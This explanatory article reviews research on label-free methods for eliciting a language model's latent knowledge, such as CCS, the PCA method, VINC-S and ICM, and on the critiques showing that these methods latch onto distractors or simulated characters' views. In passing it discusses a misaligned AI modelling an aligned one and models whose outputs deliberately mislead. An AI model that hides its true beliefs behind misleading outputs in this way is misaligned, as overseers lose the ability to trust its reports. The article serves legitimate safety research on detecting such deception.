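The fourth experiment adds no distractor and uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The default prompt presents a question and a proposed answer for the model to judge true or false. The "literal" prompt begins with an instruction to read each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" prompt begins by describing a Professor Smith who was given the same instruction.

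Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for the PCA method and k-means. The differences between prompts were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and most results on T5-11B were near chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on an irrelevant instruction to be literal.

But some of the gain may come from the instruction making the question clearer, rather than making a truth feature more prominent. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world. By this standard, the claim that a monkey's paw grants wishes is false, although it is true in the well-known story. Without the instruction, the prompt does not specify which reading the labels follow.

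The professor prompt is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Lin and colleagues found that it raised the share of true answers given by OpenAI's GPT-3 from 20.4% to 58.1%. But they count "I have no comment" as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the improvement came from uninformative answers.

A test on other questions supports the DeepMind team better. Laurito and colleagues thought that TruthfulQA had too many ambiguous questions, and their own results on it varied too much to draw a conclusion. They switched to CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, and tested the same three prompts on Mistral-7B:

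| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (with labels) | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA method | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

The labelled probe did equally well with every prompt, so the right answers were just as readable without the instruction. The prompt did affect how easily a method without labels could find them. Researchers can pick the best prompt only by checking accuracy against labels, which they lack for questions that nobody can answer. They also cannot rely on the default prompt, which did worst here.

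### Does CCS do more than find the largest variance?

Unlike CCS, the PCA method has no explicit consistency term. If the two methods still give the same answers, that term may have little effect. In the fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often the answers matched and compared this with the rate expected from two independent methods of the same accuracy. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The actual agreement was higher than expected in every case.

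This is a low bar. Two students who take the same exam also agree more often than independence predicts, because they get the same hard questions wrong. A stronger hint is that PCA reached 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy in Burns and colleagues' results, as the researcher Scott Emmons had pointed out earlier in 2023.

But Emmons also showed that the PCA method is less different from CCS than it seems. In the interview, Filan put this argument to Varma. Choose any direction in the activations, and let $u$ be the position of a "Yes" text along it and $v$ the position of the matching "No" text. Normalisation makes the averages of $u$ and $v$ zero, so the variance of their difference is

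$$\text{Var}(u - v) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[u^2] + \mathbb{E}[v^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\, 2\,\mathbb{E}[uv]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The first part is large when the texts lie far from zero. The second is positive when the two members of a pair tend to lie on opposite sides. Here is what single pairs contribute:

| $u$ | $v$ | Confidence part | Consistency part | Sum |
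|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The PCA method picks the direction with the largest total, so it rewards both of the things that CCS rewards. Its agreement with CCS therefore can't show that consistency is irrelevant. This overlap also weakens the claim by Farquhar and colleagues that future methods will probably behave alike too, since these two do despite their different motivations. Varma found the argument plausible. But it doesn't show that CCS finds truth, because any feature that differs strongly within pairs scores well on both parts, whether or not it is related to truth.

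The last row of the table shows how the methods can pick different directions. PCA can pick one with a very large spread even if it isn't consistent at all. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, seem to have found such cases in Llama-2-7B. When they used activations at the full stop that ends each text, the PCA method scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. The right answer lay along the direction with the second or fourth greatest variance, not the first. CCS still found it, so CCS does not always pick the direction that varies most.

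But the same paper supports the suspicion that consistency contributes less to CCS's accuracy than the method's name suggests. On five datasets where CCS did well, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two loss terms. The confidence term alone gave average accuracies between 81% and 100%, and the consistency term alone between 60% and 70%. They found that the confidence term pulls probes towards high-variance directions, which in these datasets often include the one corresponding to the right answer.

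### How to check a new method

Farquhar and colleagues ask later researchers to test new methods with altered prompts and to measure how closely the results match features other than knowledge. They also want evidence that a probe has found the model's own knowledge.

To test the method with altered prompts, the researchers would add random words, insert a random opinion from a named doctor, or include an instruction to be literal, and retrain it after each change. The right answers stay the same, so accuracy should too. One weak distractor is not enough, since with T5-FLAN-XXL the distractor misled the method only after being repeated several times. The researchers should report the results for every seed, mark the seed that their selection rule would pick, and compare the results with those of untrained probes rather than with 50%.

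They would then score the same probes against the inserted words and opinions, and against ordinary properties such as sentiment, negation or the order of the choices. This can help identify what a probe has learned when its accuracy shows only that it failed to find the right answer. For example, Schouten and Bloem's variant of CCS was close to chance on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. When they looked at the texts at either end of the direction it had found, they saw that it sorted them by sentiment, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The next direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

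Testing for the model's own knowledge is harder. The researchers could take questions that the model reliably gets right in a neutral setting and add a doctor who is wrong about some of them. The prompt should imply the doctor's view, for instance through the treatment she chooses, without using either label word, so that a probe can't succeed by only matching words. The final sentence should be about the illness rather than what the doctor would say. The researchers would also need cases where the model's output is wrong, to distinguish a probe that detects knowledge from one that predicts the next word.

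A method could pass all of these tests and still have found the views of a simulated expert, rather than the model's own knowledge, if that expert happened to agree with the model on every test question. Farquhar and colleagues tried but could not think of a property that only a model's own knowledge would have.

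## How have defenders of label-free methods replied?

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, who introduced CCS, don't appear to have published a direct answer to the DeepMind critique, though Farquhar and colleagues thank Burns for discussing it with them or commenting on drafts. Most replies come from other researchers, who tried to remove the distractors or add more constraints or some labels to CCS. In a 2025 paper on a different label-free method, Burns and his co-authors accept the main criticism of CCS.

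### Removing the distractors

Laurito and colleagues agree that salient features can mislead CCS, but think that better normalisation can remove many of them. Ordinary normalisation treats all the questions together, while cluster normalisation first sorts them into groups:

1. Record the activations for both texts in each contrast pair.
2. Average the two activations in each pair.
3. Sort these averages into clusters, using an algorithm that works out the number of clusters from the data.
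4. Within each cluster, normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
5. Train CCS or the PCA method on the result.

Suppose that step 3 separates the film reviews ending in "banana" from those ending in "shed". Within the "banana" cluster, the XOR of the extra word and the label word is the same for every "positive" text, so subtracting the average removes it:

| Text ends in | XOR | After ordinary normalisation | After cluster normalisation |
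|---|---|---|---|
| positive, banana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| negative, banana | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| positive, shed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| negative, shed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The right answer survives, because about half the "positive" texts in each cluster are true and half are false.

The clustering uses the average of each pair so that it doesn't separate true texts from false ones. Each pair contains one of each, so averaging should cancel the difference between them and leave what they share, such as the extra word. Clustering single texts might put the true ones in one cluster and the false ones in another, and normalisation would then erase the difference between true and false.

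This protection depends on the averages containing no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but may need more study. It could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review and their average may still reflect whether it is favourable. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, every "positive" text in the favourable cluster would be true, and normalisation would remove the signal the probe is meant to detect.

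On Mistral-7B, the method helped a lot in three cases out of four:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA method | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA method | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Results on five other models were mostly similar, although cluster normalisation made things worse on Phi-2 when the distractor was Alice's opinion.

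The distractors generally had weaker effects than in DeepMind's experiments. On three models, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the finding that probes followed the opinion of Alice the anti-capitalist. They suspect that their models were too small, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. But the biased examples did change the models' own answers. On texts about companies, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 17%, and Mistral-7B's from 96% to 39%, while the label-free probes still mostly gave the right topic. CCS was meant to find the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one, so the failed replication is also some evidence in its favour.

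Cluster normalisation barely changed how much accuracy depended on the instruction to be literal, and Laurito and colleagues don't claim that it can distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later added a professor's opinion to maths problems and found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the PCA method.

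### Could researchers check every truth-like feature?

A method that sometimes finds the wrong feature could still be useful if researchers could list all the candidates and pick the right one. Burns proposed this in 2022, in a post about models that know more than people do. He expected such a model to represent only a few truth-like features, such as what is true and what a human would say, because representing what Bill Gates would think of every sentence, for example, would rarely help it. Researchers could find one feature with CCS, then search for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burns imagined ending up with two to eight candidates, and thought that even 1,024 might be manageable.

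He also suggested ways to choose between them without labels. For example, on questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident. One commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, especially when something has deceived them, such as the doctored footage of the diamond vault.

Another commenter doubted that the candidates would be few. If a model stored each fact along its own coordinate, with 1 for the fact and −1 for its negation, a probe could reverse its reading of any coordinate and still give opposite answers to each fact and its negation. Twenty facts would allow more than a million such probes. The commenter thought this exact encoding unlikely, but expected models to store groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, which a probe could combine in the same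 way.

Another suggestion in that discussion was to use all the candidate probes rather than choose one. A safety system could consider every salient, consistent probe that classified obviously good plans as good, and reject a plan if any of them classified it as bad. This would cause false alarms whenever a simulated human was wrongly worried, but it would catch the bad plans that the model recognised as bad, provided the model's own view was among the candidates.

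Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns about how many candidates there would be. They expect very capable AI agents to simulate many others, including AIs as capable as themselves, so superhuman knowledge wouldn't single out a model's own beliefs. A misaligned AI would probably have a good model of an aligned one. An AI might even imagine a near copy of itself that disagrees only on the point in question, to consider how it might be mistaken. All these simulated beliefs could be as consistent as the AI's own. Some features might also appear only with certain prompts, so the search could miss the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say they have conceptual reasons for this view but no solid empirical evidence, and Burns's small number was also a guess.

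### Alice and Bob

In the same month as the DeepMind critique, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, which reports a simpler experiment with only two characters. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

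They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can label only easy questions and the model's outputs are unreliable on hard ones. A score of 0% means a probe did no better than one trained to predict Bob's answers, and 100% means it matched one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts.

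| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA method | 54% | 36% |

In the first column, CCS recovered about half of the gap on questions where the models had learned to give wrong answers, which is encouraging. But label-free methods are attractive mainly because they can train on questions nobody can label, and doing so made both methods much worse. One likely reason is that the full set mixes Alice's prompts with Bob's, which gives the probe another difference to learn. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the two methods gained nothing directly from being unsupervised.

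Mallen and colleagues did find one advantage of label-free methods. CCS and PCA probes that worked well on Alice's questions usually worked on Bob's too. Labelled probes were less predictable, and in the later layers they sometimes matched the answers of whichever character was responding. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a labelled method that also tends to be unaffected by the character.

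The label-free probes were also much more sensitive to wording. When the researchers used a mix of at least ten prompt styles with Mistral-7B, the CCS score fell from 67% to −1%, while the labelled probe's score fell only from 87% to 83%. Putting all the prompts in a standard frame brought the CCS score back to 52%.

### More constraints, or some labels

If consistency under negation is too weak a test, researchers can add others. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this with a method called VINC-S, which it began in spring 2023, before the critique appeared. A true statement remains true when someone rewords it, so VINC-S favours directions along which paraphrases get similar scores. It can also use labels, by favouring directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one. For a direction $w$, it maximises

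$$\alpha\,C_{\text{confidence}}(w) + \beta\,C_{\text{paraphrase}}(w) + \gamma\,C_{\text{negation}}(w) + \sigma\,C_{\text{labels}}(w)$$

where the researchers choose the four weights. With $\beta$ and $\sigma$ at zero and the other two equal, this is the PCA method. The best direction has an exact solution, so VINC-S avoids the variation between seeds that troubles CCS.

EleutherAI tested it on the quirky models, measuring how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached 0.648, only slightly above 0.63 for the labels alone and 0.611 for the PCA method. Paraphrases helped slightly at most, and the best settings gave no weight to consistency under negation, the property CCS relies on. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

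Varma thinks researchers can make progress by combining consistency tests with labels for questions whose answers they know. Whenever a probe failed, they would collect better labels for that kind of case, so the probe would rarely have to generalise very far. He expects this to work "pretty well up to some point". In Filan's interview, he said that a comment by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, had influenced his view.

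That point may come when models use concepts that people don't have. Varma credits Christiano with observing that a simple probe may be unable to read them. A model benefits from keeping information easy to read when that information helps it predict the next word, but human text won't contain words for ideas that no human has had. Varma is also more pessimistic about consistency tests for stronger models, which simulate more characters. He suggested looking instead at where beliefs arise in the network, since a model may work out what is true before it works out what someone else believes. Results from the quirky models partly fit this idea, as probes followed the truth more reliably in the middle layers than in the later ones.

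Shah likes both linear probes and contrast pairs but would nearly always use them with labels, because he sees no strong reason to expect label-free training to do better. His preference also makes sense in theory, because if truth has a representation simple enough for CCS to find, a labelled probe that favours simple solutions should be able to find it too.

### Labels that predict one another

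The 2025 paper that Burns co-wrote abandons probes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole dataset and then fine-tune it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

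$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, \text{all other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model assigns each label a high probability given the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the sum and $I(D)$.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts by giving random labels to about eight examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. ICM keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often when the fall is larger or the search is further along. The method can therefore correct early mistakes.

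Wen and colleagues compared it with CCS on Llama 3 models. For CCS they reported the most accurate layer and the better of the two readings:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

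ICM nearly matched the correct labels on two tasks and beat the crowd workers' labels on the third. Some of its lead over CCS may come from fine-tuning the model, since CCS trains only a linear probe. The team also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

Wen and colleagues cite the DeepMind critique, agree that many prominent features can satisfy logical consistency, and say that mutual predictability addresses the problem. This is partly right. CCS scores each question separately, so it can't distinguish a sensible labelling from an arbitrary one. ICM can, because a model can't predict the next label from labels that follow no pattern it recognises. But labels that follow Alice's opinion also have a pattern, and Wen and colleagues didn't test a distractor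 of this kind.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tested ICM on a concept that the model had no reason to consider. The test used pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, without telling the model about this preference. As expected, ICM did no better than chance. So ICM, like CCS, depends on which concepts are salient to the model, though it can use much richer patterns than CCS can.

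### Tests with more natural distractors

Canavan and colleagues, including Fabien Roger of Anthropic, tested whether newer methods have the same weakness, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS and the PCA method, they tested "bootstrapped" prompting, a method similar to ICM that takes less compute, in which a model labels some examples and then uses them as worked examples for the next round. They also tested a probe trained on labelled data, but only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger.

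They first added distractors to GSM8K maths problems, where the task was to choose the correct one of two solutions. When a professor endorsed a randomly chosen answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different grammatical tense changed it by less than 2.

Two other datasets already contained competing features. One consisted of political statements, each with a factual rating and a political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political leanings better than the factual ratings. The other consisted of online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. These results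 are harder to dismiss than the "banana" and "shed" results, because nobody inserted the distractors and the prompts named the property to be judged. A weakness of the political test is that an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to tell whether many of the statements are true.

Canavan and colleagues also tested methods with lopsided training sets, like those of people who look for malicious code and mostly have harmless examples. They trained methods on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then measured how well they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

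On maths problems, CCS got worse when every solution in its training set was correct, but did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. In both cases the true text always has the same label word, so normalisation should have removed the information about truth along with the label. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising and did not explain it.

The last challenge was to be uncertain where there is no right answer. The team mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A method that scores both kinds of statement alike gets 50%, and a good method should get close to 100%. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well. In the blog version, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team adds that bootstrapped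 prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The team acknowledges that the mixture is artificial, and it led some methods to separate maths from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined many probes, hoping that at least one had found the right feature, and they trained probes on unlabelled hard questions together with labelled easy ones. Combining directions from the PCA method avoided the political distractor but didn't help with the online comments. The team did not test fine-tuning, so the full version of ICM remains untested on these datasets. No technique they tried did reliably well on all three challenges. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use label-free methods where they have no answers to check against.

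### What would change the critics' minds

In a 2023 poll, five of the DeepMind paper's six authors put the chance that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies at over 95%. They put the same chance at 70% for the wider family of label-free methods based on consistency. ICM is some evidence against the second figure, because it has already produced useful training labels for a chatbot. But that is an easier task than finding out what a model knows when its outputs are misleading, which is what Farquhar and colleagues wanted from CCS.

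They named three findings that would make them substantially more optimistic:

- **A difference in mechanism.** Someone shows that an AI agent encodes its own knowledge differently from that of the characters it simulates. The middle layers of the quirky models are a hint of this, but they show only that the truth remained readable when Bob answered, not that it was the model's own belief.
- **A better loss.** Someone proposes a label-free loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect the agent's own knowledge. Mutual predictability rules out arbitrary labellings, but it would also accept the coherent views of a simulated expert.
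- **A test of success.** Someone finds an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has recovered.

A main point of disagreement with Burns and colleagues is how to judge whether CCS succeeded, because Farquhar and colleagues see no evidence that the features it recovered ever included the model's own knowledge.
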